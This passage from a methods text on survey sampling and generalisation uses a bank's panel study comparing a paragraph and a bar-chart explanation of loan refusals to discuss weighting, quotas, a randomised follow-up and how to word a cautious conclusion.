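Some bias usually remains, because weights can correct only for characteristics the team has measured. If non-experts who join panels are more patient readers than other non-experts, giving them a weight of 9 increases the effect of their patience on the average. Meng extends his formula to weighted averages, and with these weights the middle term grows by a factor of 2.8. Weighting would therefore reduce the error only if it cut the selection correlation to about a third. The team must also know the population's make-up. A bank has records of its applicants' ages and incomes, but probably not of how many know machine learning or can read a bar chart.

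Quotas set the make-up in advance, which avoids extreme weights. The best quota depends on the question:

| Sample of 200 | Margin of error for the average difference among applicants | Chance of detecting that experts and others differ |
|---|---|---|
| 180 experts, 20 others | ±.79 | 48% |
| 100 experts, 100 others | ±.35 | 89% |
| 20 experts, 180 others | ±.28 | 48% |

The margins in the first two rows are for weighted results. A team that wants one answer for all applicants should recruit groups in the same proportions as the applicants. If the team suspects that different letters suit different groups, it should recruit equal numbers from each group. Neither quota controls who volunteers within each group. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that bias remained in a poll on the 2024 US presidential election even though the pollsters had matched the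 sample to the population.

The most convincing remedy is for the bank to repeat the comparison with the next applicants it turns down, sending each one explanation A or B at random and asking them to rate it. If 200 replied, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 points between A's advantage among applicants and its advantage in the panel. The team could miss a smaller difference, so it should report the size of the advantage in each study and not just whether both were significant. It should also compare response rates for A and B, since the applicants who find B's chart hardest to read may be less likely to reply.

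### Rewriting the loan study's conclusion

Until then, the team has to fit its conclusion to the sample it has. "Applicants find explanation A better" goes too far in several ways. Suppose the 0.4-point gap also holds for the clarity score alone, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The team could write:

Two hundred members of an online panel each read about a fictional loan refusal, explained either in a short paragraph or in a bar chart. Those who read the paragraph rated it clearer (3.9 against 3.5 out of 5; 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.1 to 0.7). None of them had applied to the bank, and everyone read about the same refusal, so the averages are not reliable estimates for real applicants. The paragraph's advantage may also differ for applicants, especially those who find long text difficult or are used to reading charts.

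Peters and Carman recommend such statements, which psychologists call constraints on generality. A good one is specific enough to be wrong. "The results may not generalise" would fit any study, but if the team names people who might prefer the chart, the next team will know whom to recruit. If the team expects the result to extend further, it should also give its reason, for example that most adults read more paragraphs than bar charts. The bank could then reasonably trial explanation A with applicants, but it would not yet have good grounds for telling a regulator that applicants find it clearer.
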